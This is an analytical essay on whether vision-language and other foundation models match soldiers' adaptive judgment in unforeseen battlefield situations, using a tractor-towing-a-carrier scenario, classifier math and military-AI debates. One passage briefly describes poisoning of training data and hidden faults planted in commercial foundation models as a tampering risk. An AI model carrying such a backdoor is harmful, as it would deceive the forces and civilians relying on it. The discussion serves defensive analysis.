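# Whether foundation models' commonsense reasoning narrows the gap with soldiers' adaptive judgment

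## Soldiers' judgment, narrow classifiers and foundation models

Adaptive judgment is a trained person's ability to recognize that a situation differs from the expected one, interpret it, and change course within the commander's intent and the law. Armies depend on it because no order covers everything that happens. Military software has mostly lacked it. For example, older programs for finding vehicles in images sort each object into one of a few categories, usually even when the object belongs to none of them.

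A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data, mostly from the web, and that people then use for many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. A vision-language model is a foundation model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. It can often describe a photograph of an odd scene sensibly, which the older classifiers could not do. Some people in defense conclude that the gap between machines and trained soldiers is narrowing. Others think that describing the scene was always the easier part of matching a soldier's judgment.

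Adaptive judgment can be split into three steps: recognizing what is there, working out what it means, and choosing what to do, which can include waiting or asking. The division is somewhat artificial, since people combine these steps and return to earlier ones, but it is useful because a system can be good at one step and poor at another. For example, a model that names every object in a picture may still be wrong about what the people in it want.

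### How experienced people decide under pressure

Much of the research on fast expert decisions began with firefighters. In the 1980s the standard theory held that a good decision-maker lists the options, scores each one and picks the highest. The psychologist Gary Klein, working under a US Army contract, wanted to know whether people do this during a fire. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently.

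The officers rarely compared options. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), they recognized the situation as a typical one and already knew the typical response. At 18 points they weighed alternatives, and at 11 they faced something unfamiliar and had to construct a course of action. Nearly four in five decisions took less than a minute.

In the resulting recognition-primed decision model, as Klein (2008) describes it, a person who recognizes a situation also recognizes which cues to watch, what to expect next, which goals are plausible, and what action is typical. The person then imagines carrying out that action in the current circumstances. If it would work, they do it. If it would nearly work, they modify it, and if it would fail, they consider a less typical action, stopping at the first one that is good enough.

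The expectations matter most for adaptive judgment because they let a person find out that the recognition was wrong. When the situation is unfamiliar or events violate those expectations, the person looks for more information and reassesses.

In one of the interviews with the fire officers, an officer described leading his crew into a burning house and putting water on what looked like the seat of the fire at the back. The water did not have the effect he expected. He backed off and tried again, then noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues infer that he was responding to a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which normally go together in a known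 way. He made the right decision without correctly interpreting the scene, which suggests that a machine may not need to fully understand a scene to respond safely to it.

The study relies on officers' memories of their own decisions. The researchers inferred much of what the officers had known at each point, and they did not set out to score whether the decisions were correct. The study is therefore decent evidence of how experienced people decide, but weak evidence of how often they are right. One of the fires in the study, at an oil pumping station, was so far outside the local crews' experience that they took almost a week to contain it, made many of their decisions slowly and in groups, and eventually called in consultants. People's training also covers a limited range of situations, but they often notice when they have left that range and slow down.

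### Acting on a commander's intent

A fire officer in charge of a scene responds mainly to the fire, but a soldier acts under orders and so needs some way to tell which departures from them are acceptable. The US Department of the Army's *Mission Command* (2019) provides one with commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the conditions that should hold when it ends. It lets subordinates work toward that result when the plan no longer makes sense, while also setting limits on their freedom.

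The same doctrine describes a duty of "disciplined initiative". Soldiers must follow the plan until they realize that it no longer suits the situation, then adjust and report when they can. Before acting, they should consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination in the wider operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. If there is time, they try to report the new situation and recommend a course of action. If they are out of contact or an opportunity is about to vanish, they act. When it is unclear which of these applies, the doctrine favors acting, provided the action stays within the commander's intent.

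The Army's own example is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones, which made the two planned assaults impossible. The purpose of the plan was still clear: to put a buffer between the defenders and the troops who were about to land from the sea. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks that nobody had specifically ordered, and attacked any enemy positions they found. Some German reports overestimated their numbers tenfold.

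Soldiers also make mistakes. Klein recounts how the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacker. A machine should therefore be judged against a trained human, not against perfection.

### A tractor on the road

In an invented case, an unmanned ground vehicle is scouting a road ahead of an infantry company, with orders to report enemy armor. Around a bend it comes upon a farm tractor, which its orders do not mention, towing a damaged armored carrier. Several people stand beside the carrier, waving a white cloth.

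A trained soldier in the vehicle's place would notice the tow cable, and that the carrier has lost a track and is not moving under its own power. It matters just as much where the carrier's gun points, whether its hatches are open, whose markings it carries, whether the people are in uniform or armed, and whether their hands are in view.

Several explanations fit these facts. The people may be farmers who are hauling away an abandoned vehicle and do not want to be shot. They may be the carrier's crew trying to surrender. They may be friendly troops who have borrowed a tractor to recover their own carrier, or they may be bait for an ambush. The soldier would expect to see different things in each case. A surrendering crew should stay in the open and keep away from its weapons. Farmers have no reason to care where the gun points. In an ambush, somebody is probably watching from the tree line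 or sitting inside the carrier. The soldier does not need to choose one explanation immediately, but does need to know which observation would rule one out.

A sensible soldier would stop at a distance, take cover, hold fire, watch the carrier and the ground around it, and report to the commander and ask what to do. The law of war forbids attacking people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and a white cloth is some evidence of that intention, though not proof. Nothing on the road requires a decision within seconds, so the doctrine's test of urgency favors asking. With the radio dead, the soldier could still act on the mission's purpose, which is to let the company move safely, for example by motioning the people away from the carrier and going back to stop the company before it rounds the bend.

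The soldier could also follow the order to the letter and report "enemy armored vehicle on the road, moving toward us". If the carrier is an enemy one, the report would be entirely true, but it could get the people with the white cloth killed.

### Why a narrow classifier fails on a new object

A narrow classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. If the categories are tank, truck and car, developers train the model on thousands of pictures, each with one of those labels, until it usually gives the right label the highest score. Choosing from a fixed list like this is called closed-set recognition.

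Now show it a combine harvester. The classifier has no harvester label, but it computes a score for each label it does have. The harvester is large, heavy and boxy, so say that the scores come out at 2.0 for tank, 1.0 for truck and 0.1 for car. A standard function called softmax then turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

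| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66% |
| Truck | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% |
| Car | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% |
| Total | | 11.21 | 100% |

The classifier's output is "tank, 66%". The probabilities in the bottom row must sum to one over the known labels, so, as *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) explains, the classifier has to spread probability over those labels even when none is an adequate match. The 66% compares tank only with truck and car, and carries no information about whether the object is any of the three. For example, subtracting ten from every score gives −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9, which are far worse scores for all three labels, but the percentages don't change.

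An obvious fix is to let the classifier withhold a label. *SmoothOperator* (2026) gives the usual formal version, which computes a separate score for how well the image fits the known classes, then outputs a label if the score reaches a threshold and "unknown" otherwise. If the score is the top probability, the harvester is classified as unknown at a threshold of 70% but as a tank at 60%. Raising the threshold also makes the classifier output "unknown" for real tanks that are half hidden or badly lit.

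Even high confidence is not reliable evidence that an object belongs to a class the classifier knows. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection* reports a test on bird photographs, using a classifier built on a strong pretrained image model. The classifier wrongly accepted 16.3% of the birds from unknown classes as known ones. Among the unknown birds for which its confidence was at least 90%, it wrongly accepted 44.2%. The riskiest unknown objects are those that closely resemble a known class, and many classes on a military list closely resemble civilian objects.

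Training the classifier on an extra "other" category has limited benefit because that category has to cover everything else in the world, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes how hard it is to generalize to a space that large. Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025) warn in *Towards Open World Detection* that models can make overconfident and potentially dangerous predictions on out-of-distribution data, which differ in kind from the data they were trained on.

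Even a classifier that flagged unknown objects perfectly would leave most of the task undone. In the tractor example, the operator would learn only that something is there. Open-set recognition in the full sense means naming an object without a list of candidates, although many technical papers use the term for the smaller task of sorting known objects and rejecting the rest. A three-label classifier would probably call the tractor a truck and the carrier a tank, and it could not classify their condition or actions because it has no output for "is towing", "is damaged" or "is trying to surrender".

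### How a vision-language model works

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into three parts: an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers; a language model, which handles the text; and a link that lets the language model use the encoder's output. Designs and the order of training vary.

1. Developers train the language model on a very large body of text. The text is cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's task is to predict each token from the ones before it. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To get good at this across the web, the model has to absorb many regularities about the world, such as that harvesters work in fields and that a vehicle on a tow cable has often broken down.

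2. They train the image encoder on pictures with captions. Many encoders cut the picture into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, so that an image 224 pixels on a side becomes 196 squares. The encoder turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers) and then refines every vector in the light of the others. In contrastive training, a text encoder does the same for the captions. The procedure takes a batch of, say, 1,000 pictures with their 1,000 captions and computes how similar each picture's vector is to each caption's. It pushes the 1,000 true pairs together and the 999,000 false pairs apart.

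3. They connect the two. The link may be a small network that converts the image vectors into a form the language model can take in alongside words, or extra layers inside the language model that draw on the image vectors directly. The combined model then trains on captioned pictures, predicting each token of the caption from the picture and the earlier tokens.

4. They train the result on examples of instructions and questions about images, paired with good answers. After this it responds to a request such as "describe any vehicles on the road" and no longer just writes captions.

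The captions contain whatever words people wrote, across what Vo puts at millions or billions of image-text pairs. Because no one restricts them to a list of objects, the model can name something that was never on a label list, and it can do so in two rather different ways.

The simpler way uses only the encoders from the contrastive stage. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example. The user types some candidate descriptions, such as "a photo of a tank" and "a photo of a combine harvester", and the program picks the one whose vector lies closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot recognition, because the model does the task without any training examples of that task. To add a category, the user types another description, whereas a narrow classifier would need new labelled pictures and another round of training. But the program still chooses from a fixed list. *Beyond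 Retraining* (2025) points out that models of this type assume the right answer is among the labels supplied and have no reliable way to reject an image when it isn't. If the only labels are tank, truck and car, CLIP will put a combine harvester under one of them, just as a narrow classifier with those categories would.

The other way uses the full model, which writes its answer token by token. It can produce "combine harvester" or "farm tractor towing an armored carrier" from its general vocabulary, without a list of candidates. This is open-set recognition in the full sense, and it also involves interpretation, because the answer can include relations between objects and guesses about purpose. But an object missing from a label list may still be very common in the training data, and harvesters are common on the web. Naming one is easier than naming something the model has rarely or never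 seen, and how well models handle unfamiliar images has to be measured.

The token-by-token method is also the source of the main weakness. At each point the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the picture, the question and the answer so far. It picks a likely one, adds it to the answer and repeats. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these steps:

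p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

with every term also depending on the picture and the question. Training pushes these probabilities toward captions and answers that people wrote, and most of those are true of their pictures, so likely text is often true text. But the method contains no separate step that takes the finished sentence and checks it against the scene. When the output states something that the input does not support, such as an object that is not in the image, it is a hallucination. Developers can have a model look again and criticize its own draft, and this may well catch some errors, but the criticism comes out of the same process as the draft.

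Suppose the model is describing the scene on the road and has written "several people are waving a white". In writing about war, "flag" follows those words much more often than "bedsheet" does, so "flag" is a likely next word even if the picture shows a shirt or a feed sack. Every later word then depends on "flag", which makes "surrendering" and then "soldiers" more likely, although the people in the picture may be farmers who want their field back.

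## The case that broad pretraining narrows the gap

People who think foundation models are catching up with trained soldiers rely on four premises, though they rarely state all four together. The first is that machines fail in unforeseen situations mainly because they lack general knowledge, and the second is that pretraining on the web supplies much of that knowledge. The third is that language lets a machine describe and reason about things it has no label for. The fourth is that each generation of models does all this better than the one before.

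### Brittleness as missing knowledge

The idea that limited knowledge makes AI systems brittle is decades older than foundation models. In the early 1980s, many of the most impressive AI programs were expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to one narrow field. They often did well in that field but failed on problems just outside it. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed these failures on the lack of a large base of real-world knowledge.

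Lenat and colleagues start from what people do when something unexpected happens. When specialist knowledge runs out, people fall back on more general knowledge, a little reluctantly, because it is less powerful. Some of it is what an encyclopedia contains, and some is what its writers assume readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. The rest is specific knowledge from unrelated fields, which people use by analogy. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy force and try to contain it. The researchers planned to give a computer the same resources by building a huge store of facts and rules over about ten years.

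DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reached much the same diagnosis a generation later. DARPA (2018) quoted Dave Gunning, one of its program managers, who called the absence of common sense perhaps the biggest barrier between narrow AI and more general AI. He said a system without common sense cannot behave reasonably in unforeseen situations. DARPA's description of the resulting program, *Machine Common Sense*, divides common sense into intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and the facts an average adult knows. All three would help on the road with the tractor. An observer could use intuitive physics to infer from a taut cable that the tractor is pulling the carrier, and intuitive psychology to infer that people waving a cloth probably want to be seen. Most adults also know that tractors usually belong to farmers.

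This explains fairly well why a classifier labels the harvester "tank". It explains less well why expert systems "usually do not recognize their own limitations", a complaint by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that Lenat and colleagues quote with approval. More knowledge lets a system handle more situations, but it doesn't necessarily help the system recognize the ones it can't handle. The fire officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house knew a great deal about fires, but he got them out because he noticed that his knowledge no longer accounted for what was happening.

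### What the web supplies, and what language adds

DARPA's program pursued two ways of acquiring common sense. One was to learn from experience, as a child does. The other was to learn by reading the web, "like a research librarian", until the system could answer questions about everyday matters in words and images. Foundation models mostly learn in the second way.

The research on fire officers gives this premise some support. Those officers' judgment consisted largely of recognizing typical situations. If expert judgment generally works this way, a model trained on descriptions of many typical situations has at least part of what an expert has. Its training data describe far more fires than any officer has attended, though it has no firsthand experience of fires.

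For a vehicle or a drone, the knowledge also has to affect movement. *RT-2* (2023), from Google DeepMind, showed one way to do this with robots. The researchers further trained vision-language models on recordings of robot movements, with each movement written as text tokens, so the models could output actions the same way they output words. The researchers reported that the robots coped significantly better with new conditions and credited the web-scale pretraining. Models that turn images and instructions into actions are called vision-language-action models, and at least one company is now building them for military vehicles.

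Language matters because a sentence can combine details that a list of labels keeps separate. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gives an example in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). He says that around 2019, a model given drone imagery would report 20 people in the photo. A current model, he says, can add that none of them were there yesterday, that they are standing next to a vehicle with a certain range, and that they have particular weapons nearby.

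Much of what the newer model adds comes from outside the photograph. It needs yesterday's image to identify the people as new, and facts about the vehicle to state its range. The output is far more useful than a count, but it doesn't explain what the people are doing there. Of the three steps of adaptive judgment, the model in Allen's example mostly improves recognizing what is there and helps somewhat with working out what it means. Allen also describes models that help with choosing what to do, by recommending which aircraft or artillery should strike.

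*Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025) proposes using two models to command a team of unmanned ground vehicles. A vision-language model describes the situation in text, and a small language model uses that text to plan for the team. The researchers say that this simulates how human commanders think strategically, and they rely on the "extensive world knowledge" of language models to make it work.

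Putting the scene on the road into words is useful because the planning model can then apply everything it has learned about tractors and surrender. But the planning model depends on that description. If the first model writes "damaged armored carrier under tow" and omits where the gun points, the second may produce a plan that doesn't account for the gun.

The claim that the models keep improving lets supporters treat present failures as temporary. *RT-2* predicts that robotics will benefit directly from better vision-language models, so a robot's common sense would improve as other people improved those models. Allen's contrast between 2019 and 2026 also supports the claim. Neither source establishes how fast the models improve on rare situations, which matter most here but contribute least to an average score.

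### Better than a classifier, or close to a soldier

"Narrowing the gap" can mean the weak claim that foundation models handle unforeseen situations better than narrow classifiers do, or the strong claim that they handle them about as well as trained soldiers do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that trained soldiers respond acceptably to 90 out of 100 unforeseen situations, a system built on a narrow classifier to 5, and one built on a foundation model to 40. The gap has shrunk from 85 situations to 50. This is a large improvement, and the weak claim, that the gap has narrowed, is clearly true. But a commander who replaced soldiers with the foundation model system would still get 50 more unacceptable responses per hundred situations.

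Allen makes the weak claim when he says that the model can almost write the first draft of an intelligence report, which a human analyst then reviews. *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023), an early commentary by three staff members of the research organization RAND, also makes the weak claim. It contrasts foundation models with AI built for niche tasks, and argues that their broad training could fill gaps in human cognition that lead to civilian deaths. For example, a model could search social media posts in local dialects for signs of danger to civilians, or find places in satellite images where civilians are likely to gather. But the commentary says that the models "supplement—not replace" human analysts, and that they lack contextual reasoning, which is roughly what the soldier on the road needs.

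Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril Industries, is harder to place because he draws a bold conclusion from a modest comparison. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky* records his remark, after a TED talk in April 2025, that there is "no moral high ground" in a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor. Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey* reports that he also rejected blanket rules against letting a robot pull the trigger on the same occasion. He wanted people to judge each use separately and ask whether somebody takes responsibility for the force.

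Luckey went further in a later television interview, arguing that decisions about killing are too morally fraught for anyone to use less than the best technology available. In *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*, Thubron reports this as a case for letting machines decide who dies.

An ordinary land mine has no judgment, so even a narrow classifier with the two labels "bus" and "armored vehicle" would improve on it. The comparison therefore supports at most the weak claim and doesn't depend on foundation models. Luckey's rule about the best available technology would favor a machine over a soldier only if the machine's judgment were better than the soldier's, which goes beyond even the strong claim. The comparison with a land mine is no evidence of that.

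Scout AI, a California company founded in 2024, makes the strong claim most plainly. Its vision-language-action model, Fury, drives vehicles using cameras alone. In announcing an Army contract for ground vehicles, Scout AI (2025) said that Fury, unlike older hand-engineered systems, "delivers human-like judgment in real time". The announcement includes no measurement of that judgment or comparison with soldiers. Defense Daily's *Autonomous Technology Company Scout AI Exits Stealth With $15 Million Seed Round* describes human-level intelligence as the company's ultimate goal, which is easier to defend.

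Scout AI's demonstrations offer some support for this case. In February Scout AI (2026) presented a video in which Fury turned a commander's objective, given in ordinary language, into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones, without scripted control. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a test in which a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) planned the mission and passed parts of it to smaller models on the vehicle and the drones. They found an unarmed truck, and one of the drones destroyed it. The company's chief executive, Colby Adcock, contrasts this with older systems that follow fixed scripts, and says that retraining turns a general model into "a warfighter".

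In April Scout AI (2026) described its purpose as "translating commander intent into coordinated autonomous action". The paratroopers in Sicily had a harder task, because they had to act on their commander's intent after their plan had collapsed. Turning an objective into a plan is an ability that a narrow classifier lacks, but destroying a test truck doesn't show that a system can also notice halfway through that its plan no longer serves the objective. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs also cites, thinks the US military needs AI to stay competitive, but warns that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably when civilian ones sometimes fail at online shopping.

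In *How AI with 'nurtured consciousness' could transform warfare*, written for the Atlantic Council, James and Brahimi (2025) make a claim that sounds just as strong about a different job, which is simulating how enemy commanders think. They distinguish "taught consciousness", meaning facts and procedures, from "nurtured consciousness", which comes from culture, history and trauma. For instance, a Chinese commander shaped by the 1979 war with Vietnam might be cautious in mountains, and a model trained on Chinese memoirs and doctrine could pick that up. James and Brahimi say that with nurtured consciousness, an AI system can "reason like a human in a real-world context".

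James and Brahimi's main evidence is that chatbots have passed false-belief tasks, in which the model must predict that a person will look for an object where they wrongly believe it to be. This ability would matter on the road, where a soldier has to guess what the people with the white cloth believe about the approaching vehicle. But passing a short written test does not show that a model can predict what a general will do, let alone read a stranger's intentions through a camera. James and Brahimi expect the military uses to come later, after careful validation, and they call for oversight. James is an investor whose firm has stakes in military AI companies, and Scout AI sells the product it praises, so both strong claims come at least partly from people who would profit if buyers believed them.

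### The tired soldier

A supporter of the strong claim can also argue for a lower human standard. Soldiers in combat may have been awake for two days and are afraid of dying, while a model gets neither tired nor afraid. A fair comparison would therefore set the model against soldiers in that condition, rather than the rested, experienced soldier of the doctrine manual.

Human error kills civilians. RAND points to the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the civilian casualties in the battle of Raqqa, and a drone strike on a wedding procession in Yemen. It also cites a US Central Command spokesman who attributed mistaken strikes to human error, including misinterpretation, confirmation bias and incomplete information.

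These examples don't fit the argument very well. A drone's crew is not under fire, and the spokesman listed neither fatigue nor fear. Everything on his list could also affect a model. It receives the same incomplete video as the crew, and an early mistake, such as calling a feed sack a "flag", can skew the rest of its description, much as confirmation bias skews a person's judgment.

The argument shows that a machine need not be perfect to be worth using, but not that it errs less often than a tired soldier. That depends on the machine's error rate in the same situations, with the same mud on the lens. RAND's commentary draws a more cautious conclusion from human error. It recommends using a model as a "gut check" that compares a planned decision with past ones and flags what people may have missed, while people keep the critical decisions. This is partly because the elderly, the poor and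 rural populations are less active online, so a model's training data may underrepresent them. The people beside the carrier could easily belong to one of these groups.

### What the strong claim requires

For the strong claim to hold, models must recognize things that are rare on the web about as well as people do, not just common things that a military label list omits. What they learned from web photographs must carry over to the thermal, radar and overhead images that armies rely on. They must also describe only what the sensor detects, because a model that correctly names a tractor but adds a rifle that isn't there could get people killed.

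They must also interpret the scene. According to the survey *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (September 2026), current models rely mainly on statistical correlation, whereas human common sense involves predicting causes and effects that nobody has observed. On the road, this means working out what disabled the carrier and how a surrendering crew's next actions would differ from an ambush party's. The survey lists this kind of causal reasoning as a task for future research.

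A model would also have to judge the same situation the same way every time, even when an opponent has arranged the scene to deceive it. Finally, it would have to detect when events contradict its interpretation, and then stop or request instructions without being told to.

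## The case against, and the case for a limited role

Critics of military foundation models mainly doubt that a model can detect when its own interpretation has failed. They argue that pretraining on the web replaces one kind of brittleness with another that is harder to see. A classifier with three labels may call a combine harvester a tank, but anyone who reads the labels can predict that kind of mistake. A vision-language model has no such list, and it describes a harvester and a homemade rocket launcher equally fluently, so a user can't tell from the answer which of the two rarely appeared in its training data.

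### Failures without a warning

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that performance outside the training data degrades "unpredictably and without warning". It warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong outputs in another, and that operators cannot consistently catch them in real time. Plain-language answers may make this worse. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that such answers hide the complexity of the computation behind them.

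With older target-recognition software, a person decided in advance what the software should flag, trust or discard, according to BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). Agents built on language models, which carry out multi-step tasks, take over some of those decisions, and the paper calls the resulting risk to human judgment "potentially unmitigable". In the tractor example, a model that writes the report also determines whether the tow cable is included, so the commander may never learn that there was one.

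Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe brittleness as an often rapid decline in performance outside the training data, including after changes that a person would expect to be irrelevant. Rewording a question is one such change, so a model may give different answers to "What are the people beside the carrier doing?" and "Describe what the people next to the carrier are doing."

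The researchers, from Harvard and the US Army War College, add that careful development can itself cause brittleness. If a company trains a targeting system on data from many climates but tests and adjusts it only in temperate Europe, each adjustment improves the European results and may worsen the tropical ones, which nobody is checking. The system can then fail in the tropics even though its training data covered them.

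A model that learns from the web also learns from whatever an opponent has put there. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), a paper from the research organization AI Now, warns of planted training examples and of hidden faults introduced by the people who label data or score answers. Safety-critical systems normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into development and manufacture. Commercial foundation models lack such a record, so a military buyer cannot rule out tampering. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also describes general-purpose systems as vulnerable to hacking and manipulation.

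### What a test can establish

The critics' best argument may be that testing, the usual remedy for unreliable equipment, works badly here. Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to assess a system against a scoped and falsifiable claim, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. One such claim would be that a model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 armored vehicles in daylight drone images of open farmland. The claim that a model shows human-like judgment doesn't meet that standard.

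Even the narrow claim takes many trials to support. If a system fails in 1 case out of 1,000, its chance of passing 3,000 independent trials without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than that therefore takes roughly 3,000 flawless trials, and the result covers only situations like those in the trials. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes a "testing gap" for language models in targeting and argues for assessing systems under the conditions in which forces actually use them. But testers can't list all of those conditions in advance, and adaptive judgment matters most in the ones nobody listed, because the army could write orders for any situation it foresaw.

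The argument proves less than it seems to, because no army tests its soldiers in every situation either. Commanders trust a trained soldier partly because people's abilities carry over to new situations in familiar ways, and because people often slow down when they don't know what to do. To treat models differently, the critics need the further premise that models' errors don't follow human patterns, which would make success in one situation weaker evidence of success in the next. Researchers can test that premise by measuring how models' errors compare with people's.

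### What the critics would rule out

Khlaaf and colleagues write mainly about the spread of surveillance and targeting tools, but they also make the sweeping technical claim that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution". They say this is why companies fine-tune general models on military data. In remarks that the AI Now Institute reproduces, Khlaaf adds that some companies are pitching models already pretrained on commercial data rather than models trained only on military data. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that military-only models would not fix the inaccuracy, and conclude that armies may need to insulate their systems from commercial foundation models altogether.

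Taken literally, "cannot" is too strong, or at least very hard to check, because it is unclear what lies outside the distribution when training data is as broad as the web. A tractor towing an armored carrier may well lie inside it. Khlaaf later stated that generative AI fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". That figure deserves little weight because it isn't tied to a task, and accuracy varies widely between tasks and models.

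Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a narrower ban, which would keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions and prohibit "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers. They also worry that a border patrol system could misread warning shots as an attack and return fire. For most other AI weapons, though, they propose international testing standards that would set minimum performance after a change of context and require records of failures that appear only in use. They evidently think tests can be informative enough to base regulation on.

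In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, as well as those that target people, and to restrict the rest. This is narrower than the blanket ban it has been described as wanting. Part of the humanitarian case is legal. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on computational models risks displacing the contextual judgment this comparison needs. The article appeared in the ICRC's journal but does not state the ICRC's position. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly objects to treating probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment. For example, a 90% probability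 that a man is a fighter does not establish whether the expected harm to the family next door would be excessive.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objects to autonomous weapons only because of the technology's current limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained this objection during a contract dispute with the Pentagon, which Fortune covered in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that without proper human oversight, nobody can rely on such weapons to "exercise the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". He called today's frontier systems "simply not reliable enough" for these weapons, but said that the weapons "may prove critical" to national defense and offered to work with the Pentagon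 on reliability.

A model's maker usually knows more about its failures than outside critics do, and Anthropic was refusing a use that its customer wanted. But Amodei was also negotiating, and his statement contains no more measurements than Scout AI's announcement of human-like judgment did. He also doesn't want to remove the models from the military. He says the Pentagon uses Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other work, so Anthropic's position is close to that of people who would give the models a limited role.

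### An adviser with tested limits

Probasco, Burtell, Toner and Rudner (2024) give the fullest statement of that position in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. The title refers to King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. Probasco and her colleagues fear that commanders will place the same trust in decision-support systems (software that advises a person who then decides).

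They see nothing inherently inappropriate in using a language model this way, provided that developers confine it to a defined set of tasks and test it on them. Software that works out from an image what a sniper at a given point can see is at the safe end. What they call an all-purpose "battle buddy" is at the other end. It identifies enemy units, looks up facts about countries, analyzes intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to vehicles. Users who see it do one of these jobs well will probably try it on others that nobody has tested. The conversational interface makes this more likely because it encourages them to think of the system as a companion.

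Commanders should also ask whether the data can support the conclusion. Meteorologists have enormous amounts of data and understand the physics well, yet they can forecast reliably only about a week ahead. Uprisings are much rarer, and their causes are less well understood. Probasco and colleagues therefore prefer a system that reports that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. They consider this safer than a prediction such as "There is a 90% chance of an uprising." The commander can then ask how many cases there were and whether the current situation resembles them.

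A model can be useful as a second check even if it is much worse than a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer reviewing strike plans overlooks civilians in 10 of every 100 cases where they are present, and that a model overlooks them in 40. If the model's errors are independent of the officer's, it will catch 6 of the officer's 10 misses, leaving 4. The benefit disappears if the model misses the same civilians as the officer. It can also disappear if the officer checks less carefully because the model is there. If the officer's own misses rise from 10 to 30, the two together will miss 12, more than the 10 the officer missed alone.

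The case for using a model to translate commands is similar but weaker. A model that turns "scout the road and report armor" into a route has a limited task, and an operator can inspect the route before the vehicle moves. But Probasco and colleagues treat physical control separately from decision support, and they are concerned about the battle buddy commanding vehicles. The approved route is not enough to decide what the vehicle should do once the tractor comes into view.

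Some evidence suggests that models can draft plans well. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, 97% of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were viable. But a vendor had cleaned and standardized the data beforehand, and an operator called the results an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Preparing the data meant somebody had already defined the problem, which is much of the work in an unforeseen situation. *The Machine Staff* recommends shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and keeping most of the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it.

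Probasco and colleagues make five recommendations, all of which concern people more than software. Commanders should set criteria for when to use a system and be ready to withdraw it. Operators should train and qualify on it, and units should repeatedly show that they can carry out a commander's intent with it. Each unit should have an AI safety officer, and the military should record and share incidents. These measures are sensible, but how well they work depends on how closely people attend to the system's output.

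### Whether people would check the advice

Khlaaf thinks the attention will fail. In an interview with Democracy Now!, she called the line between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice", because people rubber-stamp recommendations, a tendency to defer to machines known as automation bias. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that human oversight often satisfies the rules on paper while incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermine it. Probasco and colleagues themselves cite reports that Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems had extensive human oversight before October 2023 and much less afterwards. Neither is a foundation model, but the pressure to go faster would apply to those too.

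Research on civilians supports the same conclusion. Work at Wharton, described in Defense One (2026), found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on them even when they know the model is wrong.

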